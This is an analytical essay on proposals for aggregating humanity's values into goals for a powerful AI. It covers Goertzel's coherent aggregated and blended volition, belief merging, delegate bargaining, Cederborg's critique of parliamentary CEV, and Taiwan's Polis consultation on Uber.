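Goertzel calls a goal and belief set a "gobs". He keeps goals and beliefs together because the meaning of a goal often depends on beliefs. For example, two people who both want to obey God want different things if they disagree about what God commands. A person can hold several gobses to different degrees, and a gobs may contradict itself. A gobs metric measures the distance between two gobses. People may disagree about metrics too, but Goertzel expects them to disagree less about metrics than about goals and beliefs.

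The AI then searches for a gobs that does well on four criteria:

- logical consistency
- compactness, which depends on how briefly a computer could represent the gobs
- average similarity to the gobses in the population
- the amount of evidence for its beliefs.

A court case shows how these criteria interact. Pigozzi (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, describes three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if and only if the contract forbade a certain action (p) and the defendant did it (q), so the verdict is the claim "both p and q". Judge 1 accepts p and q, and therefore finds the defendant liable. Judge 2 accepts only p and judge 3 accepts only q, so they both find the defendant not liable. Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q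 and rejects "both p and q", so voting on each claim gives an inconsistent set.

The simplest distance between two sets is the number of claims on which they differ, known as the Hamming distance.

| Candidate set (p, q, both) | From judge 1 | From judge 2 | From judge 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| no, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
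| no, no, no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| yes, yes, no (inconsistent) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The inconsistent set is closest to the judges' views. CAV treats consistency as one criterion among four, so it could select this set if the designers gave consistency too little weight. To prevent that, the penalty for the contradiction must be greater than one point of distance.

Three consistent sets tie with a total distance of 4. A different kind of average wouldn't break the tie, because each set has distances of 0, 2 and 2. Evidence might narrow the choice. If a video shows the defendant performing the action, judge 2's set drops out, and only the meaning of the contract remains in dispute. Compactness would then favour liability, since "p and q" is shorter than "q and not p". But in a language with a basic word for "allowed" and none for "forbidden", the other set would be shorter, and liability shouldn't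 depend on vocabulary. If the judges disagreed about goals rather than facts, evidence couldn't narrow the choice, and compactness and the designers' weights would decide the result.

### Belief merging and judgment aggregation

Two academic fields study nearly the same search. Belief merging, from computer science, combines conflicting databases or expert opinions into one consistent set, and researchers also apply it to goals. Judgment aggregation combines a group's answers to logically connected questions. Both fields usually treat consistency as a strict requirement, which would rule out the inconsistent set in the table.

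Pigozzi reports a result that Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved in 2007, a counterpart of Arrow's theorem. It applies when the questions have enough logical connections, as they do in the court case. A rule always copies the same person if it accepts any consistent judgments, always returns complete and consistent answers, respects unanimity, and decides each claim only from people's views on that claim. The result doesn't apply to rules that minimise distance because they violate the last condition. Under those rules, the group's answer on p can depend on what people think about q.

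That seems reasonable for connected claims, but it makes the result depend on which claims are listed. Suppose we add a fourth claim to the court case, "the defendant must pay", which merely restates the verdict. Judge 1's set, which answers yes to everything, now has a total distance of 6, while the sets of judges 2 and 3 each have a total of 5. Judge 1's set loses because the verdict is counted twice.

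Duddy and Piggins (2012), in *A measure of distance between judgment sets*, blame the Hamming distance for this kind of double counting. Their alternative counts the smallest number of logically coherent changes that turn one set into another. Judge 1 can reach judge 2's position in one step, because giving up q also forces judge 1 to give up "both". Judges 2 and 3 are two steps apart. The total distance is 2 for judge 1's set and 3 for each of the others, which breaks the tie in favor of judge 1's set and makes the defendant liable.

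*The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging* (2011) also covers the "drastic" distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for any others. With this distance, the three judges tie again. Pigozzi notes that merging by the drastic distance is strategy-proof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting, whereas merging by Hamming distance generally isn't. But the drastic distance ignores partial agreement, so a compromise that nobody already holds would score as badly as possible. This makes it a poor fit for CAV.

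Using degrees instead of yes-or-no judgments, as Goertzel's gobses do, doesn't remove the difficulty. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) points out that averages and medians can also produce inconsistent results. Suppose one person thinks a field is 1 km wide and 3 km long, and another thinks it is 3 km wide and 1 km long. Both believe its area is 3 square kilometres. Averaging their beliefs gives a field 2 km wide and 2 km long with an area of 3 square kilometres, but a field with those dimensions would have an area of 4.

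Some experiments with PLN, a probabilistic reasoning system, gave Goertzel a practical reason to prefer belief merging, which compares whole sets of beliefs, to fixing one belief at a time. He started with inconsistent beliefs and repeatedly replaced one with another that fitted the rest better. Sometimes the resulting beliefs were very far from the originals, even though a consistent set existed close by.

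For example, suppose a list has five opinions, each of which should match the ones next to it, and mismatches nearer the top are worse. The first opinion is yes and the other four are no. Changing the second to yes removes the mismatch with the first but creates a milder one with the third. Changing the third then creates a still milder one with the fourth, and so on until all five are yes. This process changes four opinions, when changing the first to no would have been enough.

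Goertzel concludes that CEV might similarly end up far from anyone's present views, or never settle, even when a good compromise is available. He gives no data from the experiments and accepts that repairing beliefs isn't the same as extrapolating a person. Ending far away is also not always a failure, since we would hope for a large change in a slave owner who thought for long enough. The observation is a good reason not to assume that many small improvements must lead somewhere nearby, but it doesn't show that we should want them to.

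### The free parameters

To run CAV, somebody has to choose how to take averages, measure compactness and evidence, test consistency, and search for the best gobs. They must also decide how to trade off the four criteria, either by assigning weights or by looking for a Pareto optimum across the criteria. In the court case, the inconsistent set would be a Pareto optimum, because no other set is as close to the judges' views.

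Goertzel also suggests a way to choose the metric, which is to look for one that is compact and similar to the metrics people already hold. This requires a default way to compare metrics, and he thinks going any further would be overkill.

The choice of average can matter a lot, as the three blocs show. Blocs 1 and 2 rank the policies P, Q, R from best to worst, and bloc 3 ranks them R, Q, P. Each ranking can be treated as three judgments about whether P is better than Q, whether Q is better than R, and whether P is better than R.

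| Shared ranking | Distances from blocs 1, 2, 3 | Sum | Sum of squares | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | 0, 0, 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| P, R, Q | 1, 1, 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Q, P, R | 1, 1, 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Q, R, P | 2, 2, 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| R, P, Q | 2, 2, 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| R, Q, P | 3, 3, 0 | 6 | 18 | 3 |

An AI that minimises the sum of the distances puts P first, as majority voting did. If it squares the distances before adding them, large disagreements count for more. It then has to break a tie between a ranking with P first and one with Q first. If it instead minimises the largest distance, four rankings tie, and any of the three policies could come first.

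Goertzel calls the free parameters "a feature not a bug". He sees CAV as a general method that thoughtful people, or AIs, could use to produce a family of goal systems and then argue about which to adopt. He strongly suspects that CEV would have as many parameters if anybody specified it as precisely, and that one of them would determine whether Fred "really" wants to marry Susie.

Goertzel is probably right about CEV, and it is better to have these choices in the open. Halpern and colleagues criticise current training on human feedback for settling conflicts between values without showing how. But a family of goal systems is of no use until somebody picks one, and Goertzel offers no procedure for picking. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) observes that different methods of aggregation will plausibly benefit different stakeholders, and calls for transparency about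 the process. Transparency would let bloc 3 learn that it lost because of an exponent, but wouldn't give the bloc a say in choosing the exponent.

### Prejudice, rare needs and power

An AI that works from people's present goals has to deal with the hatreds among them. In a LessWrong discussion of *A review of proposals toward safe AI*, one commenter wrote that CAV would include people's wishes for death to outsiders unmodified and so destroy the world. A second commenter asked what evidence there was that extrapolation would remove such wishes. The first conceded that some ways of extrapolating probably would and others wouldn't, but maintained that leaving the wishes as they are fails. The second concluded that if pointing an AI at human minds doesn't reliably exclude terrible values, we may need an alternative to both that approach and a formal ethical theory.

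The critic exaggerates, because CAV doesn't carry out each wish separately. A rare hatred hardly affects the average, and the evidence criterion counts against a hatred that depends on false beliefs. A common prejudice is much more dangerous. If 90% of people want to subordinate the other 10%, a gobs that includes this goal is closer to the population's goals than one that rejects it. Goertzel accepts that CAV would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side than CEV would, but it still "feels more human" to him.

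Averaging can also neglect rare needs. Suppose one person in a thousand depends on a medicine that everyone else would prefer not to pay for. If similarity is the only criterion, the best gobs leaves the medicine out. Ed Porter objected in the comments on Goertzel's post that a desire very important to a minority should sometimes outweigh a weaker desire of the majority. David Hart guessed that Goertzel meant to include importance and would expand on it in later versions, since OpenCog, Goertzel's AI platform, already tracks the importance of its items. Goertzel replied that a fuller account would discuss such details. Weighting goals by importance would help the people who need the medicine, but the AI would then have to compare how much different people care, which brings back the problem of choosing Harsanyi's weights.

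Porter also doubted that powerful groups would ever hand control of such a technology to the public. He wanted to make society wiser before anyone tried to aggregate its wishes. Another commenter, Tim Tyler, asked whether a government that regarded all its citizens equally was likely to build the AI. Goertzel declined to estimate the odds, but he could easily imagine a private organisation building it, giving it goals based on CAV, and then making a deal with governments. In that case, the organisation would presumably choose the parameters, and most people would have no part in the deal.

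Goertzel didn't expect education or better web technology to make humanity much wiser, and he thought CAV could produce something valuable even if they didn't. He argued that common human gobses are very similar to one another compared with all the gobses that could exist. That similarity is a good reason to hope CAV would avoid outcomes nearly everyone would hate, but it doesn't help the three blocs choose among P, Q and R.

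### The missing prototype

Goertzel thought that CAV was simple enough to prototype immediately, using either agents controlled by OpenCog or simpler agents whose goals and beliefs were written in propositional logic. A version for all of humanity would have to wait until computers could scan and interpret human brains, which he thought might happen within a few decades. Tyler asked what would happen if intelligent machines arrived first. Goertzel answered that an AI generally inclined to please people might develop the brain scanners itself. Tyler pointed out that this assumes somebody has already worked out how to make such an AI.

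No one appears to have published a prototype. LessWrong's wiki entry on CAV mentions prototyping only as an intention. The court case is small enough to solve by hand, but the number of candidate sets doubles with each added claim, and 50 yes-or-no claims allow more than a thousand trillion combinations. Pigozzi describes a method that needs less computation, the average-voter rule, which considers only the sets that people actually submit and picks the one with the smallest total distance from the rest. For CAV, this would mean giving the AI the goals and beliefs of one unusually typical person. Since hardly anyone is completely consistent, the result would probably also lack the coherence Goertzel wanted.

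Ben Goertzel revised the proposal in 2012, before anyone had tested it. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*, he found that people confused aggregation with averaging, so he recast the idea as a "conceptual blend" of different values and perspectives.

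## Extrapolating each person separately, from 2010

Goertzel dropped extrapolation because he doubted that an AI could tell who Fred would become. Other writers kept extrapolation but changed the order of the steps, so that the AI extrapolates each person separately and only then combines the results. This lets the designers trace each wish to the person who holds it and debate the combining rule on its own. CEV needed such work, since even Nick Tarleton (2010), who recommended it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics*, described parts of it as still underspecified.

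### Growing up alone or together

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to model people who "had grown up farther together", not the person you would become by making all your decisions alone in a padded cell. People change by dealing with one another, and he hoped the model would capture the social influences that make them nicer. He accepted that nobody can predict social life in detail, but thought the same was true of a single mind.

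Suppose two neighbours have each done the other a real wrong. More knowledge won't end their feud, but an apology might. If the AI extrapolates them separately, neither can receive an apology, so the AI has to combine two hostile wishes that might have disappeared if it had extrapolated them together.

Joint extrapolation has its own drawback, which is that it could erase a minority's values. If the AI simulated a small religious community living among billions of outsiders for fifty years, the simulated members might lose their faith, and the AI would then find no disagreement to respect. Separate extrapolation preserves the community's wishes until the bargaining begins.

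A compromise is to model each person in a full society but record only what that one person comes to want. Other people's wishes would then count only as far as that person cares about them. One argument for this is that two AIs serving different groups would presumably negotiate if they met, and the result should match what a single AI serving both groups would have done. This match is easier to arrange if the merging starts from individuals.

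The compromise still requires some merging before the final step. If Dave's values depend on his experiences, different models of his surroundings produce different extrapolated Daves, and no fact settles which is correct. The AI must merge these possible Daves before it can enter a wish on Dave's behalf. This is the same problem Goertzel raised about Fred, and it applies to joint extrapolation too. The designers could at least use a different rule for merging one person's possible selves than for merging strangers.

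Yudkowsky had considered an AI that gives every individual their own wish. He thought it might make sense as a final arrangement but not as a starting point. People who begin with a collective decision can later choose to separate, but if they begin separately, nobody can redesign the rules for how individuals affect one another, so any mistake in those rules is permanent. This objection is strong against an AI that makes no collective decisions, but weaker against one that combines separate wishes into one decision, because that decision could be to replace the procedure.

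Yudkowsky's other objection applies to both. A six-month-old baby doesn't want to become an adult; that goal comes from its parents and genes. Extrapolating the baby alone might therefore produce a very capable infant rather than an adult. He raised the same problem for people with Alzheimer's disease or brain damage, who might not want what others would consider a rescue. The designers could appoint guardians, but then the designers would be deciding whose own wishes don't count.

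### Adding the results

*CEV-inspired models*, a LessWrong post from late 2011, proposes a deliberately simple model to give people something definite to criticise. The AI predicts what each person would choose in particular situations and, where those choices are inconsistent, how the person would repair them. It offers a set of consistent alternatives to anyone who doesn't see why consistency matters. This gives each person a utility function, which the AI scales so that utility is 1 if it does exactly what that person wants and 0 if it works entirely against them. The AI then adds everyone's utilities together.

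This kind of scaling reduced bloc 3's influence because the bloc had something terrible to fear. In a commenter's more everyday example, Alice and Bob both like cookies, but Bob hates whippings. Suppose there are ten cookies, each worth one point to either of them, and a whipping is worth minus 90 points to Bob. Nobody intends to whip Bob, but the possibility makes his scale 100 points long, while Alice's is 10. A cookie therefore adds 0.1 to the total if Alice eats it and 0.01 if Bob does, so Alice gets all ten.

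One proposed remedy was to set each person's scale using only Pareto-optimal outcomes. Nobody wants the whipping, so it is excluded, and a cookie counts equally for both. But this fails if a third person would enjoy seeing Bob whipped. Some Pareto-optimal outcomes then include the whipping, so Bob's scale is 100 points long again and he loses his cookies.

People could also gain by changing what they want. Someone who stopped caring about differences among very good outcomes, and among very bad ones, would have a steeper utility scale in the middle, where most real decisions fall. One suggestion was that the AI work out what people would have wanted if they had expected it to pick one person at random and obey that person, since no one gains by lying under that rule. Another commenter asked how far back the AI should look, and whether children should benefit if a parent altered their utility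 functions in the womb.

### Bargaining under supervision

In January 2010 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also writes on decision theory, suggested on LessWrong a way to avoid comparing people's utilities. The designers would build one AI for each person, with that person's utility function. At a set date, a supervising program would pick one of these AIs at random and let it take over the universe. Until then the AIs could negotiate, and the supervisor would help them enforce their agreements. If they all agreed on a plan, it would no longer matter which one the supervisor picked. Dai thought there was little question that this was fair, because everyone would start with equal bargaining power.

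Blocs 1 and 2 would each choose P and bloc 3 would choose R, so the outcome depends on the lottery, which gives P a two-thirds chance and R a one-third chance.

| | Bloc 1 | Bloc 2 | Bloc 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery over the blocs' AIs | 8.33 | 7.67 | 1.67 |
| Q for certain | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 58% chance of P, 42% chance of Q | 8.74 | 7.74 | 1.68 |

Blocs 1 and 2 would refuse Q, the natural compromise, because the lottery is better for them. All three blocs would accept the mixture of P and Q in the last row. However well bloc 3 bargained, it couldn't get more than about 1.8, because bloc 2 would prefer the lottery to any deal that gave bloc 3 more. Each bloc has the same chance of winning, but the result is lopsided because two of them share a favourite.

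One practical objection to Dai's scheme was that a person whose ideal amount of something is 6 could build an AI that wants 12 and gives up the excess in return for concessions elsewhere. Dai replied that bargaining theorists already worry about this, and that AIs would have to solve the problem anyway to deal with one another. Another objection was that powerful people would never accept equal shares. Dai answered that designers could distribute bargaining power differently and still use the method, which is true, but somebody would then have to choose the shares.

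A deeper problem, which Yudkowsky had pointed out, is that a delegate might threaten to adopt a terrible policy just to gain leverage. Dai proposed setting a floor under each delegate's utility at the value of the lottery. Delegates would then treat any worse outcome as equal to failed talks, so a threat made only for leverage wouldn't work. But the floor doesn't help against a person who sincerely wants something terrible, because that person's chance of winning the lottery has already lowered its value.

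### A parliament of delegates

Bostrom's imaginary parliament starts from the same kind of lottery as Dai's scheme. He designed the parliament for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is true, with delegates representing the theories. A delegate can use most of its limited influence on the few decisions that matter most under its theory. Parliamentary CEV applies this model to humanity, with one delegate for each extrapolated person.

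Later writers called institutions "extrapolated volitionist" if they start from what people want now and aim for what they would want after more study and reflection. Some of these designs give each person one vote in a moral parliament. Others take account of how credible people's judgments are, as shown by how much of their wealth they bet on them. All are meant to help everyone do better by their own considered standards, probably in ways that would surprise them.

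Weighting people by their stakes would favour the rich, who can afford larger ones. A commenter on *CEV-inspired models* defended giving wealth some influence, arguing that people often become rich by postponing their own consumption and letting others invest the money. Others replied that people also become rich through inheritance, lotteries and robbery. One of them added that a very poor person may have to postpone far more than a rich one, so an AI that rewarded patience might have to favour the poor.

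### How cruelty buys influence

Thomas Cederborg's criticism of parliamentary CEV concerns people who want to hurt others for its own sake. The short calculation about heaven and hell has already shown that a few of them could ruin the lottery for everyone. A case with 100 people shows where their power comes from. Ninety-nine of them would each give everyone 10 if chosen as dictator. The last would give the others −1,000. For an ordinary person, the lottery is worth

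0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −0.1

An ordinary delegate should accept anything better than the lottery. The 99 would therefore accept a world that gives them nothing, in which the hostile person could have all the resources. The hostile delegate doesn't have to threaten anyone, because the rules already give him a 1% chance of doing what he wants.

The worse his wishes are for other people, the less those people will settle for.

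| What the last person would give each of the others | The lottery's value to an ordinary person |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 9.9 |
| −100 | 8.9 |
| −1,000 | −0.1 |
| −2,000 | −10.1 |

A selfish dictator, who would take everything and leave the others with 0, can lower the worst deal they would accept by only a tenth of a point. One who would give them −2,000 can make them accept a world that is worse for them than nothing. These are the worst deals the 99 would accept, and a bargaining formula might give them something better. The hostile person also has a reason to compromise, because he is 99% likely to lose the draw. But a rule that gives people bargaining power in proportion to the harm they would do is perverse, whatever formula is used afterwards.

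Cederborg adds that even a mild wish for heretics to suffer gives a person an advantage, because the lottery depends on what that person would do as dictator and on how much the victims would mind.

The calculation depends on how rare such people are. If only one person in a million were hostile, the lottery would fall below zero only if the harm were about a million times as bad as the best outcome is good. If a powerful AI offered people a wonderful life with near certainty and a one-in-a-million chance of the worst thing it could do, some would refuse, but many would probably accept. But hostile wishes may be more common than that. In figures cited during the debate, over 16% of people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. Agreeing with a statement is easier than acting on it, so this figure probably overstates how many would do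 it.

Yudkowsky accepted the criticism on Arbital and added that anyone who couldn't reliably see the point, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. The flaw was easy to miss because the lottery works well for its original purpose. Few people give any credence to a moral theory on which they should suffer as much as possible, but in a population of billions, someone else may well want them to.

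### Bob, Dave and an empty set

An obvious fix is to limit what the lottery winner may do. David Dalrymple, an AI researcher, proposed that the winner should choose only among Pareto improvements over a world without superintelligence. The winner could not choose to hurt heretics, because that would leave them worse off than they are now.

Cederborg replied that the list would be empty. He imagined Bob, who believes that anything as powerful as a superintelligence has a duty to punish heretics. Bob considers an AI that neglects this duty unethical, and he thinks a world whose fate depends on an unethical AI is worse than a world with no AI. Dave is a heretic who strongly objects to being punished. A powerful AI would make things worse for Dave if it punished him and for Bob if it didn't. Cederborg argued that no powerful AI can therefore be a Pareto improvement for all humanity if humanity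 includes even one Bob and one Dave.

A critic first answered with an example in which nine heretics and one fanatic share twenty new cakes. The fanatic gains a point for each cake he receives and loses a point for each one a heretic receives. If he gets eleven and each heretic gets one, he gains 11 − 9 = 2 points and everybody is better off. Real fanatics and heretics do trade, so the gains from a deal must sometimes outweigh the hatred. Bob, however, objects to who is in charge, and he won't give up that objection in exchange for any number of cakes.

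The critic then argued that Bob's wishes might not survive extrapolation. He said that much moral disagreement comes from differences in experience and knowledge, which extrapolation would reduce, and that "heresy" may mean nothing to people who know the truth about the universe. Cederborg answered that Bob has no factual mistake to correct. Bob's position combines ordinary sentiments, such as anger at a bystander who could have stopped a crime and fear of the wrong people taking power. An extrapolation that removed all of these would replace Bob's morality with one he would find horrifying, and it would have to do the same to everyone like him. The critic put the chance that such views would disappear at only 20% and called the estimate unstable.

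The argument also works without hatred. In Cederborg's other example, two followers of ancient Egyptian religion disagree about which period had the true version. Builders had used the stones of an older temple for a newer one, which was later destroyed too. One man thinks that anyone who can rebuild the older temple from those stones must do so, and the other thinks the same about the newer temple. Almost nobody else would mind either choice. But if both men would rather have no AI than one that neglects this duty, there are again no Pareto improvements.

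The critic eventually agreed that Bob's objection succeeds against a baseline of no superintelligence, and he suggested comparing each plan with what would happen if the AI already existed and did nothing. Against that baseline, Bob could no longer object to the AI's existence. Cederborg replied with a second Bob, who doesn't think an AI that never acts is in charge of anything, but objects once it acts and still doesn't punish Dave. The critic found the second Bob less convincing than the first.

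Cederborg is right that the Pareto rule, in this setting, gives each of several billion people a veto over everything, so a single immovable objection is enough to stop the AI. Economists can recommend a policy as a Pareto improvement because they ignore people who want their neighbours to burn in hell, but a sovereign AI that counted everyone could not ignore them. Nobody can yet say whether any immovable objectors would remain after extrapolation, and under this rule the AI could act only if none did.

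### Filters and vetoes

One response is to remove hostile wishes before the bargaining starts. The contributors' vote described on Arbital has a fallback of this kind, though it is meant for a different problem, in which the AI finds that 90% of humanity would want a world where they may own and hurt artificial people. If the contributors vote no, the AI extrapolates all humans again but discards any part of their decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors then vote on the new result, and the AI shuts down if they reject that too. Arbital's defence is that people who think it acceptable to act without regard for others can hardly complain when somebody does the same to them.

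In the 100-person case, this filter would remove the last person's cruelty, and a lottery over the 99 ordinary people would be worth 10 to each of them. Its effect on Bob is less clear, because he thinks punishment is a duty and may care about other people's welfare in every other respect. The filter also depends on the contributors to notice that something has gone wrong.

Cederborg's critic suggested a narrower filter, under which people could ask the AI to stop Dave cracking his knuckles but not to make him suffer. If a man simply enjoyed the sight of burning heretics, the AI could show him a convincing illusion. Cederborg objected that a wish can be terrible for Dave without mentioning his suffering. A fanatic might want all heretics to undergo a specific ritual, or to be in whatever situation would make the fanatic feel the most regret. Nobody could list all such wishes in advance. An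 illusion also wouldn't satisfy a man who cares about what actually happens to heretics, since his delegate would know it was an illusion.

Cederborg's own solution is to leave Bob's values unchanged and give Dave a say over any wish that concerns Dave. More generally, each person should have meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that refer to them. Cederborg considers this necessary for basic safety, though far from sufficient. He argues that without it, an ordinary person has no reason to expect an AI built from billions of people's wishes to want to help rather than hurt that person, even if nobody has yet worked out how a particular design would go wrong.

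In its strongest form, this gives each person a veto over what is done to them. Ninety-nine people could veto the last person's plans for them, leaving him little to bargain with. This protects individuals far better than a lottery does, and it is the most promising idea in the debate. But it requires a way to decide which wishes refer to whom. Bob wishes for an ethical ruler without mentioning Dave, but granting his wish means punishing Dave. The dispute over the temple stones isn't about how any living person is treated, so neither man's veto would settle it.

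Even when the boundary around each person's affairs is clear, respecting it can rule out an outcome that everyone prefers, as Amartya Sen proved in 1970. In his example, a prude and a libertine have one copy of a scandalous book. The prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it herself than let the libertine read it. The libertine most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have it go unread. If each has the final say over their own reading, the prude declines and the libertine reads the book, though both would prefer that the prude read it. An AI that gives them this final say must therefore reject the outcome they both prefer, unless it lets them sign a contract in which the prude promises to read the book and the libertine promises not to.

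## Coherent blended volition, from 2012

The prude and the libertine could reach the outcome they both prefer by talking and signing a contract. Ben Goertzel's second proposal extends this idea to all of humanity, who would work out shared goals among themselves and then give them to the AI. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) called this coherent blended volition (CBV) in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. They changed the name only because people had confused coherent aggregated volition (CAV) with averaging, but in practice CBV is a different proposal. People combine their views themselves instead of leaving it to a program, as in CAV, and everybody has to agree that the result keeps enough of the essence of their own view.

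### Blends and averages

The idea of a conceptual blend comes from Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner's book *The Way We Think* (2002). On their theory, people form new concepts by picking out key parts of existing ones and combining them. A houseboat, for example, has the rooms of a house and the hull of a boat. Goertzel and Pitt add that a good blend is compact, resembles each of its sources, and makes sense as a whole.

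Suppose half of a town wants a 40-metre dam for electricity, and the other half wants no dam because it would flood a valley. The average is a 20-metre dam, which might produce little power and still flood the valley. A blend might be a set of turbines that need no reservoir. To find it, somebody has to know why people want or oppose the dam, not just what height they prefer.

For the three blocs, a blend would be a new policy. If they could devise one worth 8, 7 and 5 to them respectively, it would be better than Q for all three. But such a policy may not exist, however well the blocs get on.

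### How people would make the blend

Goertzel and Pitt thought the internet of 2012 was bad at producing blends because people mostly met others who shared their interests, exchanged very short messages, and got search results that matched what they already liked. They wanted long exchanges about difficult subjects and about feelings between people who would not normally meet.

Their main model is a method from Adam Kahane's book *Solving Tough Problems* (2004). They credit the method with helping to end apartheid peacefully. Opponents sit down together and imagine several possible futures in great detail. Doing this together builds trust, and concrete situations help people let go of unhelpful abstractions. Sometimes the group has an idea that neither side would have had alone.

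Online, a moderator would remove insults so that people felt safe saying what they think. An AI could do this, or it could facilitate a panel using the Delphi method. In this method, anonymous experts submit their views, a facilitator summarises them, and the experts respond in further rounds. Goertzel and Pitt suggest that a very intelligent AI could run such a panel with far more people, choose participants who disagree, and identify conflicts for the next round. Since few people have time for every detail of policy, the AI could also decide routine questions from a profile of each person's beliefs and let people step in on contentious ones.

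Goertzel and Pitt think that people working together would define human values better than the software in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would, and that discussion tools would be easier to build than software that could extrapolate anyone's volition. They accept that the discussions may involve much of the same extrapolation, since people learn and reconsider as they talk. The two feuding neighbours could apologise to each other, so nobody would have to predict whether an apology would work. This is the greatest advantage of coherent blended volition over CEV, because a person's actual agreement is much better evidence of consent than a machine's prediction that they would agree.

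The advantage shrinks once the AI starts deciding from profiles, which are predictions too. A facilitator that writes the summaries has a lot of influence over what people agree to. Some people, such as babies and people with severe dementia, cannot join a discussion. CEV at least tries to count them, whereas under CBV somebody would have to speak for them.

The timing is also awkward, because Goertzel and Pitt want the blend ready in time to guide the first powerful AIs, but their enlarged Delphi panel relies on an AI of "vast intelligence". A weaker AI might be good enough to moderate the panel, but it would have to do so for billions of people.

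### What counts as enough

CBV has no measure of "enough". One way to test the condition is to let each bloc name the lowest utility it will accept.

| Lowest utility accepted by blocs 1, 2, 3 | Acceptable policies |
|---|---|
| 5, 5, 4 | Q and R |
| 6, 5, 4 | Q |
| 5, 5, 5 | R |
| 6, 5, 5 | none |

When all the blocs are fairly easy to please, the condition doesn't settle which policy to adopt. This rewards stubbornness, because bloc 1 can get its way by claiming that nothing below 6 is enough, and bloc 3 can get its way by holding out for 5. If both do this, no policy passes and everyone stays at zero.

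It also gives each person a veto. Bob, who thinks a superintelligence must punish heretics, would reject any blend that spares Dave, and Dave would reject any that punishes him. Unlike a program comparing fixed preferences, a discussion might change Bob's mind. But if even one such person remained unpersuaded, there would be no blend.

Goertzel and Pitt soften the condition once, writing that the parties must agree "to some extent". They also accept that some discussions will end with people agreeing to disagree, though by then it may be clear where their values diverge. That seems realistic, but the AI would still need a way to handle the remaining disagreement. Hsiao, Lin and colleagues, in *vTaiwan*, describe a Taiwanese consultation process that aims for "rough consensus" instead. This stops a single holdout from blocking everything, but somebody must then decide which objections to override,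 and the people overridden lose the protection that made CBV attractive.

If everybody did accept a blend, Goertzel and Pitt would use it as input for the AI's top-level goals. They would place each goal in a network of related concepts, so that its meaning doesn't depend on a single number, and have the AI balance goals that conflict. This is a sensible way to store goals, but it doesn't explain how to turn a negotiated text into goals. People often agree on a text because its wording is vague. A blend that includes both respect for tradition and equal opportunities for girls may satisfy everyone until the AI has to run a school. If the AI decides what the words require, it is again doing much of the combining.

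### How Polis finds common ground

The best-known attempt at such a blend was a public consultation about the ride-hailing company Uber in Taiwan. Audrey Tang, then a programmer with the civic-technology group g0v and later Taiwan's digital minister, recounts that Uber entered the country without asking anyone's permission. Its UberX service undercut taxis by using drivers without professional licences or passenger insurance, and taxi drivers surrounded the transport ministry in protest. After mass protests in 2014, g0v had helped the government set up a consultation process called vTaiwan. Its legitimacy had depended on all the domestic stakeholders taking part and agreeing, which Tang says did not work for Uber. The organisers therefore began by surveying the public with a program called Polis. Tang described the result in a 2016 blog post titled *Uber responds to vTaiwan's coherent blended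 volition*.

In Polis, people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's, but they cannot reply to one another. In *Polis* (2021), Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, a group that includes the program's developers, explain how it sorts the voters. It records the votes as +1, −1 and 0, and fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. It drops anyone with fewer than seven votes. It then finds the two directions in which the votes vary most and uses them to draw a map that places people who vote alike close together.

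Polis finds groups on the map by placing several centres, assigning each person to the nearest one, moving each centre to the average position of its members, and repeating the last two steps. It tries two to five groups and keeps the number that gives the most compact and clearly separated groups. To avoid constant changes, it switches to a new number only after that number has come out best four times in a row.

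Polis then estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement as (1 + agree votes) ÷ (2 + all votes), and multiplies the groups' shares together. Suppose one group has 900 people and another has 100.

| | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Everyone | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90% | 20% | 83% | 0.19 |
| Statement B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |

A head count would put statement A first, but Polis ranks B higher because both groups mostly support it. This protects a minority much better than an average does, provided that the minority gets its own group. If the program spread the 100 people evenly across two larger groups, 83% of each group would agree with A, which would then score about 0.69 and rank first. Polis creates at most five groups, so the one person in a thousand who needs an expensive medicine would almost certainly not get their own group.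 Polis also did not account for how much people cared about a statement, although Small and colleagues planned to add this.

People write the statements, but a formula still selects which ones to present as common ground, and different formulas select different statements. *UberX 自用車載客* ("UberX private cars carrying passengers"), a web page about the consultation, lets readers compare several formulas on its 197 comments. One picks the comments with the most votes. Another picks the set that gives as many people as possible at least one comment they support. Suppose each formula picks two comments, and 60% of people support A and B while the other 40% support only C. The first formula picks A and B, and the second picks C and either A or B.

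### The Uber consultation of 2015

Small and colleagues report that close to 2,000 people took part, of whom 1,238 remained after Polis dropped those who had cast too few votes. *Sorting a Public*, by Moats and Tseng, counts 1,737 participants and 47,539 votes. g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* lists more than 4,000 participants. The organisers had invited taxi and Uber drivers and advertised on Facebook to recruit a varied group, but the participants were still self-selected.

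In Tang's account, which Nishio excerpts, four groups of participants quickly merged into two. One wanted Taipei to cancel Uber's company registration, and the other preferred Uber to taxis. Polis displayed the most widely supported statements first, so people tried to write ones that would appeal to both sides. A statement by Irvin Chen won 95% support across the groups. It called on the government to use the opportunity to make the taxi industry improve its management and quality control, so that drivers and passengers would get the same quality of service as with Uber.

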